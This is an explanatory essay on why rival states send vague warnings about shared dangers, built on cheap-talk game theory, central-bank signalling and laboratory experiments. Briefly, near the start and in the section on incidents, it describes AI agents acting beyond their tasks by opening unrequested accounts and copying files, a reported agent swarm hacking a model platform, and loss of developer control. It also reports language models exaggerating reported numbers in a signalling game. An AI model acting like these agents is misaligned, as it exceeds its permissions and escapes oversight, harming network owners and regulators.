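# Strategic vagueness in diplomatic warnings about shared dangers

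## Warnings between rival states, and what makes one vague

States sometimes warn a rival about a danger that threatens them both, such as a reactor accident whose fallout is drifting across the border. The sender is the state that knows of the danger and issues the warning, and the receiver is the state that gets the warning and must choose a response. Senders do not always share everything they know, and some warnings contain almost no information.

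In a hypothetical case, states A and B are rivals, but companies in both rent computers from the same cloud providers and download software from the same public repositories. A's cybersecurity agency notices AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human supervision, acting on these shared networks in ways nobody expected. The agents open accounts that nobody asked for and copy files to machines unconnected with their work. A sends B a three-word message, "anomalous activity detected."

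A could have added which AI system it had seen, on which networks and since when, how it knew, and what B should do about it. Governments have agreed on lists of such details for other dangers. Under the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state reporting an accident must give its time and nature, its exact location where appropriate, and the facility or activity involved. It must also give the accident's cause and foreseeable development (text in the Irish Statute Book). *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a longer, voluntary list for AI. It was written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and its 29 items were chosen from 88 candidates. The 88 included the date, the severity of the harm, the type of model and how autonomously the system acts.

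Real events have come close to the invented one. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 agents belonging to the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced this in one sentence of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), without specifying what a message would contain.

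Why would a state send a vague warning when it could say more, and does such a warning help the state that receives it?

### Interests that partly agree

A has a reason to warn B because both lose if the agents spread, but they are still rivals, so A also has reasons to be careful about how it does so. American policy in September 2026 reflected both this shared interest and the rivalry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" with China, ABC News (2026) reported in *Bessent*. Twelve days earlier, according to Lim and Kok, three US agencies had formally accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, a charge that China rejects.

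In the invented case, A may want B to react more strongly than B would choose, because every server that B shuts down makes A safer at B's expense. But A may also want B to react less strongly, because B might cut the shared networks that A's companies depend on, or mistake the agents for an attack by A. A may want to hide how it found the agents or where they came from. It might have found them while spying on B's networks, or they might have escaped from one of A's own laboratories, and the details that would help B most could reveal this.

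The bias is the gap between the response that the sender, A, wants and the response that is best for the receiver, B. In a simple example, the severity of the danger runs from 0 (a harmless fault) to 1 (the worst catastrophe the two states could suffer). B's response runs from 0 (doing nothing) to 1 (shutting everything down), and the best response for B equals the severity. If the severity is 0.4, B's best response is 0.4, but A would like 0.5 if the bias is 0.1, or 0.3 if the bias is −0.1.

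*Intentional Vagueness* (Blume and Board, 2008) measures each side's loss as the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants, as many economists do. Suppose the severity is 0.4 and the bias is 0.1, so B wants a response of 0.4 and A wants 0.5. If B does nothing, B loses 0.16 and A loses 0.25. If B learns the truth and responds at 0.4, B loses nothing and A loses only 0.01. So A gains a great deal if B knows roughly how bad things are, and a little more if B thinks they are slightly worse. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant in the same position. She would like the employer to think she is somewhat more able than she is, but not so able that she gets a job she cannot handle. The applicant and employer both know how large the bias is, whereas two rival governments may have to guess.

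A single severity number is also a simplification. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, grade the harm from AI incidents on five levels and reserve international escalation mostly for Level 4 (severe) and Level 5 (catastrophic). When they tried the levels on real cases, the mass production of sexual deepfakes scored Level 3 in several categories of harm and Level 4 in none, although regulators had clearly treated it as severe. They also escalate some events before any harm has appeared, such as a developer's loss of control over its system. A severity number also doesn't show what kind of danger the receiver faces, or where.

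### Cheap talk and detail that the receiver can check

A gives up nothing by sending its three words, and B has no way to check them. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, called this "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication", usually known as cheap talk. But A can still be harmed by B's response. If B acts on a false alarm and cuts the shared networks, A's companies suffer too. As Farrell and Rabin point out, a misinformed listener makes mistakes, and when interests are close enough those mistakes hurt the speaker. Cheap talk can therefore be honest even between people who would lie whenever it benefited them.

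Two of their examples show how the credibility of a claim depends on the speaker's interests. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer thinks the two equally likely. The employer wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low. In the first example Sally wants the same, because the wrong job would leave her bored or overwhelmed, so she tells the truth and the employer believes her. In the second example the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability in either case, so the employer learns nothing from the claim and gives her the easier job because it is the safer choice. If her ability is in fact high, both would have been better off with her in the demanding job, but she can say nothing to show this that she would not also say if her ability were low. A state that always wants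 its rival alarmed would have the same trouble being believed when the danger was real.

Economists analyse such cases by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own while the other's stays fixed. In the first example, it is an equilibrium for Sally to tell the truth and the employer to believe her. It is also an equilibrium for Sally to babble and the employer to ignore her, because she gains nothing by telling the truth to an employer who ignores her, and the employer gains nothing by listening to babble. Farrell and Rabin think this second equilibrium absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, but the definition does not exclude it. An equilibrium can be a bad outcome that neither side can fix alone. If B discards A's alerts unread and A therefore takes no care over them, A gains nothing by taking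 more care, and B gains nothing by starting to read them.

Most of the interesting cases lie between the two job examples. When interests are completely opposed, as in a zero-sum game, cheap talk conveys nothing (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*). When they partly agree, a sender can credibly report a range that contains the truth, but not the exact point (Sobel and Crawford, 1982, *Strategic Information Transmission*).

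Some of what A left out was verifiable detail, information that the receiver can check for itself, and so would not have been cheap talk. If A had sent the file signature of a program that the agents were copying, a short string of characters computed from the file, B could have searched its own machines for the same program. If A had sent a network address from which the agents worked, B could have looked through its own traffic records. Such details are no harder to send than "this is serious", but B need not take A's word for them. However, B can confirm that the file is there without learning whether it is dangerous, or whether A knows of others.

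Detail also gives B more ways to respond. If B knows what kind of danger it faces, or where, it can take a targeted step, such as blocking the address or deleting the file. Otherwise it can only take a general precaution, such as closer monitoring everywhere.

### Telling vagueness from silence, lies and ignorance

Several quite different things can leave B poorly informed. In the first four rows below, A has established that the severity is 0.7.

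| What A knows | What A sends | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Severity is 0.7 | "Severity above 0.3" | Coarse message |
| Severity is 0.7 | "The activity is serious" | Loose wording |
| Severity is 0.7 | Nothing | Silence |
| Severity is 0.7 | "Severity is 0.2" | Lie |
| Something is wrong, severity unknown | "Anomalous activity detected" | Ignorance |

A coarse message, such as "above 0.3", has a clear meaning but covers a wide range of cases. B can rule out the mildest cases but learns nothing about which of the others it faces. Different readers, or the same reader on different days, may interpret loose wording differently. A's analysts might call anything over 0.5 "serious" while B's duty officer keeps the word for 0.8 and above. This can happen without any wish to mislead. Blume and Board cite engineers who meant different things by "oscillation" when describing sensor data from gas turbines,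 and an experiment in which thirteen people counted the red and the blue squares on part of a colour chart and no two gave the same numbers. A sender with something to hide can take advantage of such words.

Researchers use "vague" for both coarse messages and loose wording. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, study a game in which one player knows whether a joint project has low, intermediate or high value and can send the other a message about it. They call a message vague if it names several values, such as "intermediate or high", or none. By that definition "severity above 0.3" is vague. Blume and Board call a language vague when identical messages do not always lead to identical interpretations, so for them "severity above 0.3" is not vague. Serra-Garcia and colleagues note that Agranov and Schotter call "x is high" vague and "x is between 0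 and 2" ambiguous. In the broad sense that covers both coarse messages and loose wording, a warning is vague if it is less informative than the sender could have made it.

A bare alert, such as A's three words, is a warning that something is wrong, with no further detail. Those words are coarse because they fit almost any severity above zero, and loose because the two sides' analysts may not agree on what counts as an anomaly. Whether a bare alert is also a vague warning depends on what A knew when sending it.

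Unlike silence, a bare alert between states tells B that A claims to have found something. On most days A has nothing to report and stays silent, so B cannot tell on which days A had something and withheld it. Laboratory games tend to hide this difference. In the game of Serra-Garcia and colleagues, a player can send a blank message, and the other player knows that the sender had information and chose not to share it.

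Silence need not involve deceit. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells the employer before it hires her, it hires her for that task at a lower salary, and her payoff is 2 while the employer's is 5. If she keeps the knowledge to herself, it hires her as a manager, and each gets 3. Her silence raises her own payoff without misleading the employer, but it lowers their combined payoff. A government that hoped to trade its knowledge of the agents for a concession would be in much the same position.

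A lie is a statement that the sender knows to be false. Serra-Garcia and colleagues count any untrue statement as a lie, which works in a game where the informed player cannot be mistaken. But A's analysts can misjudge severity, and an honest error is not a lie. In their scheme, a vague message is truthful if it is blank or if the real value is among those it names. So "severity above 0.3" is truthful at 0.7 and even at 0.95, even if it led B to prepare for something much milder. Loose wording is harder still to classify as false. If A described a danger of 0.7 as "moderate", B might complain afterwards but could hardly prove a falsehood.

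Finally, a warning may be vague because the sender knows no more. Gomez and colleagues describe incidents in which an AI developer sees the triggering event, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but cannot see the harm, which happens outside its own systems. A's agency could easily be in that position, able to see the agents on the shared networks but not what they do inside B's. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* allows for this by requiring only data "as then available" to the reporting state. Similarly, nuclear plants in the United States must notify the regulator within 1 to 24 hours of discovering an incident, depending on its severity, and must keep reporting as it unfolds. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) draws on this arrangement to propose similar rules for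 AI companies. A careful sender's first message may therefore contain as little detail as an evasive sender's, and on the first day B has only the text to go by.

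## How a conflict of interest makes warnings coarse

Even if A knows exactly how severe the danger is, could report the number without effort or penalty, and has no secret to protect, A may have only two or three messages that B can believe, or none. This can happen just because A wants B to respond somewhat more strongly than B would choose to. Crawford and Sobel showed this in 1982 with a model that economists have since applied to credit ratings, stock reports and legislative debates.

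The simplest version of the model uses the same severity scale and squared losses as the earlier example of A and B. When the severity is t, B's best response is t and A would like t + b, where b is the bias. Both sides know b, and B thinks every severity equally likely before it hears from A. A learns t and sends a cheap-talk message, and B then chooses a response.

### Why exact numbers stop working

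Suppose the bias is 0.1, A reports the severity as a number, and B takes the number at face value. When the severity is 0.4, A wants a response of 0.5, so it reports 0.5. But B knows the bias and can work out that A is adding 0.1, so B starts subtracting 0.1. A then has to report 0.6 to get the response it wants, which gives B a reason to subtract 0.2, and so on. At every step one side would gain by changing what it does, so there is no equilibrium in which A reports exact numbers.

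Rounding the numbers a little doesn't help. Suppose A has two messages, and B responds to one at 0.50 and to the other at 0.55. A prefers the higher response when the response it wants is above 0.525, which happens when the severity is above 0.425. So A sends the milder message only when the severity is below 0.425. B knows this, so it would respond to the milder message at some level below 0.425 instead of at 0.50, and the original pair of responses can't last. In general, any two responses that A can bring about must differ by at least twice the bias. With a bias of 0.1, that allows at most six responses, and the actual limit is two.

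Sobel and Crawford proved that when the sender wants a stronger response than the receiver at every severity, in every equilibrium the severity scale divides into a finite number of intervals and A reveals only which interval the danger falls in. The wording doesn't matter, so A could send colours instead of ranges, as long as B knew which colour stood for which range. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a sound proof of the same theorem.

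### Where the boundaries fall

With two messages, "below a" and "above a", B responds to each at the midpoint of its range, because every value in the range is equally likely and the midpoint gives the smallest expected squared error. So B responds at a/2 to the milder message and at (1 + a)/2 to the graver one.

At a severity of exactly a, A must be indifferent between the two messages. If A preferred the graver message there, it would also prefer it at severities slightly below a, and would send "above a" when that was false. B would then have to revise its reading of both messages. Indifference means that the response A wants, a + b, lies exactly halfway between B's two responses:

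a + b = ½ [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. B chooses a response of 0.15 when A says "below 0.3" and 0.65 when A says "above 0.3". If the danger's severity is 0.3, A wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both of B's responses.

With more messages, the same condition holds at every boundary. If there are N messages, write the boundaries as a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to a_N = 1. At each boundary aᵢ between two messages,

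aᵢ + b = ½ [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2],

and rearranging gives

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

So each interval is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. If the lowest interval has width w, the N widths add up to Nw + 2bN(N − 1). They must also add up to 1, so w = 1/N − 2b(N − 1). Adding up the first i widths gives the position of every boundary:

aᵢ = i/N + 2bi(i − N).

The lowest interval must be wider than zero, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The maximum number of messages rises slowly as interests get closer. Four messages require a bias b below about 0.042, and ten require one below about 0.0056.

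### How much gets through

The table gives the largest possible number of messages for several biases. The last column gives the squared distance between B's response and the severity, averaged over all severities. If B hears nothing useful, it responds at 0.5 every time, and this average is 1/12, or about 0.083.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Boundaries | B's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
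| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The square root of the expected squared error gives B's typical miss on the severity scale, which is 0.29 with no information, 0.18 when the bias is 0.1, and 0.13 when it is 0.05. Even a warning that only separates "below 0.3" from "above 0.3" removes more than half of the expected squared error. At a bias of 0.25, two messages would need a boundary at zero, so A would never send the milder one and B would learn nothing. Even then, both sides want a stronger response to a worse danger, and A would rather have B know the truth than guess.

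Coarse warnings also hurt A. A's expected loss equals B's plus the square of the bias, for a total of 0.041 when the bias is 0.1. If A could commit to telling the exact truth, it would lose only 0.01. A would therefore want to promise this before learning the severity, but would want to break the promise once it knew.

Two coarse messages work where exact numbers fail because A can no longer exaggerate slightly. Suppose the severity is 0.25, so that A wants a response of 0.35. The truthful message brings a response of 0.15, which is 0.2 too weak for A. The false one brings 0.65, which is 0.3 too strong. The false message misses by more, so A tells the truth.

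The intervals widen towards the top because B discounts alarming messages from a sender inclined to alarm. When A says that a danger is mild, it speaks against that inclination, so B can believe a fairly precise statement. But "above 0.3" covers seven tenths of the scale, so B cannot tell a moderate fault from a catastrophe.

### Senders who want a weaker response

If A instead fears an overreaction, the bias is negative. With a bias of −0.1, the same formula puts the boundary at 0.7. B responds at 0.35 to "below 0.7" and at 0.85 to "above 0.7", and its expected squared error is again 0.031. A's milder message now covers most dangers, including quite serious ones. Its graver message is fairly precise, and B has good reason to believe it.

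The severity that a bare alert implies depends on whether A wants B to respond strongly or to hold back. Suppose that A and B have two standard messages, a bare alert and an explicit emergency warning. If A wants B to respond strongly, A sends the bare alert only for severities below 0.3, and B's best response to it is 0.15. If A wants B to hold back, A sends the bare alert for severities up to 0.7, and B's best response is 0.35. So B should take a bare alert more seriously when it comes from a state that fears overreaction. The implied severity also depends on what else A could have sent. If the other message were a routine notice, the alert would be the graver of the two, and A would send it for severities above 0.3 in the first case and above 0.7 in the second.

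With a bias of 0.25 or more in either direction, the alert conveys nothing about severity, even if A knows the severity precisely. An uninformative alert therefore doesn't show that A is ignorant or tried to mislead anyone. The argument applies only to claims that B cannot check, which excludes claims about things like file signatures and network addresses.

### Ranges in central banks' announcements

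*Cheap Talk and the Fed* (Stein, 1989) is an early application of this idea to government statements. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, knows more than the public about its future policies. Because it also wants to influence what people expect, it cannot announce its objectives both precisely and credibly. Stein argued that it can still communicate something by giving ranges for its goals.

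Haubrich, in *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy*, illustrates the argument with a bank regulator. The regulator privately prefers a certain level of risk in banks' lending, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the banks want to take 1/24 more. If the regulator announced its exact preference, the banks would add 1/24 to it. The regulator would therefore understate its preference, and the banks, expecting this, would add more. But the regulator can credibly announce "low" for preferences below 1/2, "medium" for those between 1/2 and 5/6, and "high" for those above 5/6. The lowest range is the widest because the sender, here the regulator, wants a weaker response than the receiver would choose.

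Haubrich also reports Conlon's (1994) objection that nothing in the argument so far stops the regulator from inventing a new range. Banks that hear "medium" guess that the regulator wants 2/3, add 1/24, and choose a risk level of 17/24. If the regulator instead announced "between 5/12 and 5/6" and the banks believed it, they would choose 16/24, slightly less risk. Small lies would then be possible again, the banks would learn to discount them, and the system of three ranges would stop working. The banks can prevent this by refusing to read improvised announcements literally, for example by adopting a much more cautious view of what the regulator wants. For A and B, this means that A must not be able to shift B's response slightly by adding "probably around 0.45" to a standard message. That may be hard to arrange, because diplomats are used to reading small changes of wording closely.

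The argument also treats the banks as a single receiver. If many banks each want a different amount of extra risk, an unexpected announcement can affect them differently, and the equilibrium may again break down. A warning to a government has a similar problem if the cybersecurity agency, the military and the network companies would each respond differently.

### Several equilibria, some of them uninformative

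Whatever the bias, there is an equilibrium in which A babbles and B ignores it. When the bias allows three messages, there are also equilibria with one and with two. So the table gives upper bounds, and the two states may do worse.

Crawford and Sobel favoured the equilibrium with the most messages, because both sides prefer it before the sender learns its information. Once the sender has that information, it may prefer an equilibrium with fewer messages. If the bias is 0.1 and the severity turns out to be 0.35, A wants a response of 0.45. In the two-message equilibrium B responds at 0.65, but if B ignored all messages it would respond at 0.5, which is closer to what A wants.

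In *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, Gordon (2011) studied players who each keep choosing their best reply to what the other has just done. He showed that when the sender always wants a stronger response, this process settles on an equilibrium with the largest possible number of messages. Suppose A and B, with a bias of 0.1, begin by dividing dangers at 0.5. B responds at 0.25 and 0.75, and given those responses, A does better to divide dangers at 0.4. B adjusts to 0.2 and 0.7, A moves the boundary to 0.35, and the boundary keeps moving towards 0.3. The process even leads away from babbling. If A began to use a separate word for only the very mildest cases, and B understood it, the boundary would climb from near 0 to 0.15, then to 0.225, and on towards 0.3.

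Learning of this kind takes many rounds in which each side sees how the other behaves. Two governments that exchange a warning every few years won't learn much by trial and error, and mistrust could keep their warnings uninformative for a long time. They could skip many of these rounds by agreeing on a scale in advance, but agreement alone cannot make a scale credible if it is finer than the bias allows.

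Gordon also describes a test, proposed by Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), that rules out any equilibrium in which a sender facing the mildest possible danger would rather reveal its severity. When the severity is 0, A wants a response of 0.1. Babbling gives it 0.5, which is worse for A than if B knew the truth and did nothing. The two-message equilibrium gives it 0.15, which it prefers to 0. So babbling fails the test and the two-message equilibrium passes.

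### When every sender wants the same thing

Sobel (2007) points out in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk* that cheap talk can convey information only if senders who know different things want different responses. Sally fails this condition in Farrell and Rabin's second job example because she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability. A state that wanted its rival's networks shut down regardless of the danger would fail it too.

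Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, found a similar failure in a model of two groups that each fear attack. Each group is either normal, preferring peace if it expects peace from the other, or bad, always choosing conflict. Before they act, one group can send the other a reassurance. Both kinds of sender gain if the other group holds back, so if sending a reassurance doesn't directly lower the sender's payoff, both kinds send one and it conveys nothing. If sending one lowers the payoff slightly, by a different amount for each kind, it conveys some information.

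The result depends on the situation modelled. In earlier work on arms races by Baliga and Sjöström (2004), which Gyarmathy and Lukyanov discuss, free talk could sharply reduce the chance of a race when groups determined to arm were rare. A warning about a shared danger also differs from a promise of peace, because a sender that wants a reaction in proportion to the danger wants different reactions to different levels of danger. The failure is more likely when B doubts that there is a shared danger and suspects that A wants B's networks down for reasons of its own.

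### When the bias changes with severity

The formulas assume the same bias at every severity, but a government might play down small faults to avoid embarrassment and exaggerate grave ones to get help. Gordon's paper sets out what is known about biases that vary with severity. If the sender wants a stronger response than the receiver does at every severity, or a weaker one at every severity, the number of messages is always limited. If it wants a weaker response than the receiver does to the mildest dangers and a stronger one to the gravest, equilibria exist with any number of messages. In all other cases, Gordon proved only that equilibria exist either with any number of messages or with every number up to some limit.

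The limit on the number of messages can disappear if the bias changes direction. Under the boundary condition, neighbouring intervals differ in width by four times the bias at the boundary between them. Suppose that A wants a weaker response than B does below a severity of 0.5 and a stronger one above it, and that the bias grows steadily with the distance from 0.5. The intervals then shrink as they approach 0.5 from below and grow again above it, so any number of narrow ones can fit around 0.5, where A and B agree. The extra messages are of limited use for warnings because they distinguish between moderate dangers, while the gravest ones still share a wide interval.

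B may also have evidence from its own sensors. Moreno de Barreda (2010) showed in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* that such evidence can make the sender's messages less informative, even though it would seem to keep the sender more honest. A state that invests in its own detection might therefore receive vaguer warnings, although it would also depend on them less.

### Repeated warnings

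States deal with each other repeatedly, so a reputation for exaggeration could hurt a state later. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2026) studies a sender, A, and a receiver, B, who face a new problem in every period and learn the truth after each one. Full honesty is then possible. A reports the exact severity and B responds accordingly, but B ignores A from then on if it ever catches A exaggerating.

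The threat in this arrangement is weak. If B stopped listening, both sides would lose, so they would have every reason to renegotiate and go back to cooperating. A knows this in advance and has less to fear from being caught. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that once the two sides can renegotiate, B can no longer get its ideal outcome, or anything close to it. In the best arrangements that survive, A can tell the exact truth, but B has to reward it with a response somewhere between what A wants and what B wants, always at least slightly closer to what B wants.

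With a bias of 0.1 and a severity of 0.4, B's response is between 0.40 and 0.45. B's squared error stays under 0.0025, compared with 0.031 when the two sides meet only once. B does worse as A's bias grows, but always better than with no information. So a receiver that wants precise warnings over many years may have to respond to them slightly more or less strongly than it would like.

Kivinen and Kuzmics assume that both sides eventually see the true severity, what A sent and how B responded. They also assume that each new severity is independent of the last. These assumptions suit routine incidents better than rare emergencies. If B acts on a warning and no disaster follows, B may never learn whether the warning was exaggerated or the response worked.

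### What biased senders do in experiments

Laboratory tests support the main prediction, that senders reveal less as interests diverge, but people usually reveal more than they would in any equilibrium. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003; journal version 2006), Cai and Wang ran the game with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it, and the receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded it by a fixed amount, the bias. Players never met the same partner twice.

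The table compares what Cai and Wang observed with the most informative equilibrium. The correlation between the secret number and the message would be 1 if the message tracked the number perfectly and 0 if it conveyed nothing.

| Bias | Correlation, equilibrium | Correlation, observed | Receiver's average points, equilibrium | Receiver's average points, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
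| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

The extra information did not help the receivers. With a bias of 4, babbling is the only equilibrium, and a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 could expect 71.6 points. Receivers averaged only 65.8, because many believed messages that they should have discounted. When the message was "5", the secret number averaged 3.25 and was 1 in 44% of cases. Senders averaged 36.9 points, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium. In a session of 31 rounds, Cai and Wang found no clear sign that players moved towards the equilibrium.

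Their explanation is that people think only a step or two through the cycle of exaggeration and discounting. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they were told. More sophisticated senders named the number they wanted the receiver to choose, and more sophisticated receivers subtracted the bias. About three quarters of the players fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated one. Naive receivers lost when they were matched with senders who exaggerated.

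Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar over-revelation among players in Taiwan. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, tested a harder setting, in which two senders competed for a receiver's attention and each sender alone knew its own bias. These senders also revealed more information than the equilibrium predicts, because they exaggerated consistently, but they exaggerated more over time. Rival governments often have to guess each other's bias too, so honesty in the simpler experiments may be a poor guide to their behavior. Diplomats also have far more at stake than students, and more time to think about how the other side will read a message.

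Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave the sender's role to eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1, its bias and the payoff rule, and wrote a short message to the receiver. The models mostly announced the true number plus their bias, so a model with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.40 typically reported 0.52. The researchers scored the messages from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information). At the four positive biases they tested, the models averaged between 0.82 and 0.96, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 for the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

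This exaggeration is the first step of the spiral, and a receiver that knows the bias can subtract it. The receiver in this experiment was a statistical program fitted to the models' messages, so it corrected for the bias, and the models gained nothing by exaggerating. Coarse messages would have left them worse off. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out, the experiment therefore cannot show what the models would do where vagueness benefits the sender.

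Some of the models could produce coarse messages when prompted. When the researchers told them how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, the four reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. The formula for the boundaries is very likely in the models' training data, so the reasoning models may have recalled it instead of working it out.

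## Choosing loose words when sharper ones exist

When A says "severity above 0.3", B knows exactly which dangers the words cover. Diplomats also use words without such a boundary, like "serious", even when they could give a number or a range. Lipman (2025) asks what anyone gains from words like these in *Why is Language Vague?*, an essay that dates back to 1999 and whose entire abstract is "I don't know." People could agree that "tall" means over 6 foot 2, for instance, but they never have.

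### Lipman's puzzle

Lipman sets conflicts of interest aside because people use vague words even when they are trying to help each other. The speaker and listener want the same response, but the speaker has too few words to describe every case exactly. A vague speaker sometimes uses different words for the same case, so the listener cannot tell exactly which cases a word covers.

Suppose that A and B share all interests and that the danger's severity is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1. A has only two words, "minor" and "serious". It says "minor" at 0 and "serious" at 1, and tosses a coin to choose between them at 0.5. When B hears "minor", the severity is twice as likely to be 0 as 0.5, so B's best response is 0.17. Its best response to "serious" is 0.83. B's squared error averages 0.056.

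When the danger is 0.5, both of B's responses miss by the same amount, so A loses nothing if it stops tossing the coin and always says "minor". Once B knows this, it can respond with 0.25 to "minor" and 1 to "serious", and its average squared error falls to 0.042.

Lipman's proof works the same way for any number of cases and words. If a speaker in the best possible language chooses at random between two words, both must work equally well, because otherwise the speaker would drop the worse one. The speaker can therefore always use the same one without loss, and the listener may gain from knowing which. So a precise language always does at least as well as the best vague one.

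A word can also be unhelpful because it groups the wrong cases. Lipman describes a speaker who has two words for three states, two of which call for the same response. In a warning, three equally likely states might be agents loose on a cloud provider's machines, agents loose in a software repository, and a false alarm, and B should respond in the same way to both real dangers. If A says "anomaly" for the cloud case and the false alarm, and "incident" for the repository, then hearing "anomaly" only lowers B's probability of a real danger from 2/3 to 1/2. If A says "incident" for both real dangers and "anomaly" for the false alarm, B learns all it needs to know from the same two words.

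Even if A cannot measure severity exactly, Lipman argues, A would still have a belief about it, and the best language would divide beliefs precisely. "Serious" could mean "we think it at least 60% likely that the severity is above 0.5". People may also learn words from examples and never see the boundaries, but Lipman replies that for something measurable they could look the boundary up in a dictionary, and two governments could write one.

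Lipman thinks vague words are useful but that existing models fail to capture why. They may be useful because people cannot foresee every case, which is why contracts use phrases like "with all due speed". Two states drafting an agreement about warnings might write "significant incidents" because neither can list in advance everything it would want to hear about.

### Vague words that convey uncertainty

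Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, reply that a word is vague if its meaning contains an unsettled threshold. "Tall", for example, means "taller than t" for some t that nobody has fixed. They reject random choice between words as the definition, since a mathematician who sometimes writes "x ≤ y" and sometimes "y ≥ x" is not being vague. A speaker can use a vague word consistently, and it can be more informative than a precise range.

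In one example, a speaker is unsure how many people attended an event. The number is a multiple of 10 from 0 to 80, and the speaker has ruled out 0 and 80. The speaker gives 40 a probability of 64%, 30 and 50 a probability of 16% each, and the remaining four numbers 1% each. The narrowest truthful range is "between 10 and 70", but a listener who hears only that would give each of the seven numbers the same probability, about 14%.

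"Around 40" means "within t of 40", where the listener doesn't know t. Numbers close to 40 are consistent with more values of t, so the listener gives 40 a probability of 20%, 30 and 50 a probability of 16%, and numbers further away lower probabilities. Égré and Spector measure how far the listener's beliefs are from the speaker's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match. It is 0.65 after "around 40" and 0.89 after "between 10 and 70".

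The comparison leaves out messages that state the probabilities outright, which would do even better. Égré and Spector exclude them as cumbersome, and Lipman points out in a postscript that the result depends on this exclusion. Such messages are awkward in conversation, but a ministry drafting a warning can add a line that gives the probabilities. "Around 0.4" therefore makes most sense in a first message sent in a hurry, when A has little more than a best guess.

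### Why a sender moves its wording towards alarm

Blume and Board's *Intentional Vagueness* restores the conflict of interest that Lipman set aside. In their model, language is already loose, and the receiver may misread what the sender meant. They ask whether a sender would add to the confusion on purpose.

The severity is either 0 or 1. A sender who knows it is 0 is "type 0", and one who knows it is 1 is "type 1". Each type chooses a wording on a scale from 0 (the mildest) to 1 (the gravest). The receiver's reading of the wording follows a bell curve centred on the chosen wording, with standard deviation s. Losses are squared distances and the sender's bias is positive, as in most of the earlier examples. The receiver's best response therefore equals the probability it gives to severity 1 after reading the message.

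The messages would be sharpest if type 0 sent 0 and type 1 sent 1, because the two sets of readings would then overlap least. Type 1 does send 1, since it wants a response above 1 and graver wording brings a stronger response. But type 0 has a reason not to send 0. If the bias is 1/2, it wants a response of 1/2, but a receiver who recognised it as type 0 would not respond at all.

Blume and Board work through a case with a bias of 1/2, a prior probability of 3/4 that the severity is 1, and s = 1/2. Suppose the receiver expects type 0 to send 0. If it reads exactly 0, it allows for the chance that it has misread a grave message and responds at 0.29. Type 0 wants a response of 0.5, which a reading of about 0.23 would produce, so type 0 does better to send 0.23. Once the receiver expects 0.23, it treats that reading as a milder sign than before, and type 0's best message rises to nearly 0.26.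 The adjustment stops there because type 0 now wants to send exactly what the receiver expects. If the receiver expected 0.52 instead, type 0 would want to send a milder message, about 0.19.

For a bias of 1/2 and a prior p above 1/2, the equilibrium wording for type 0 is

1 − s√(2 ln(p/(1 − p))), or 0 if this is negative,

which gives 1 − 0.5 × √(2 ln 3) = 0.26 here.

The receiver's expected squared error would be 0.19 if it ignored the message and 0.09 if type 0 always sent 0. When type 0 sends 0.26, the error is 0.125, so type 0's choice of wording deprives the receiver of about a third of the possible improvement.

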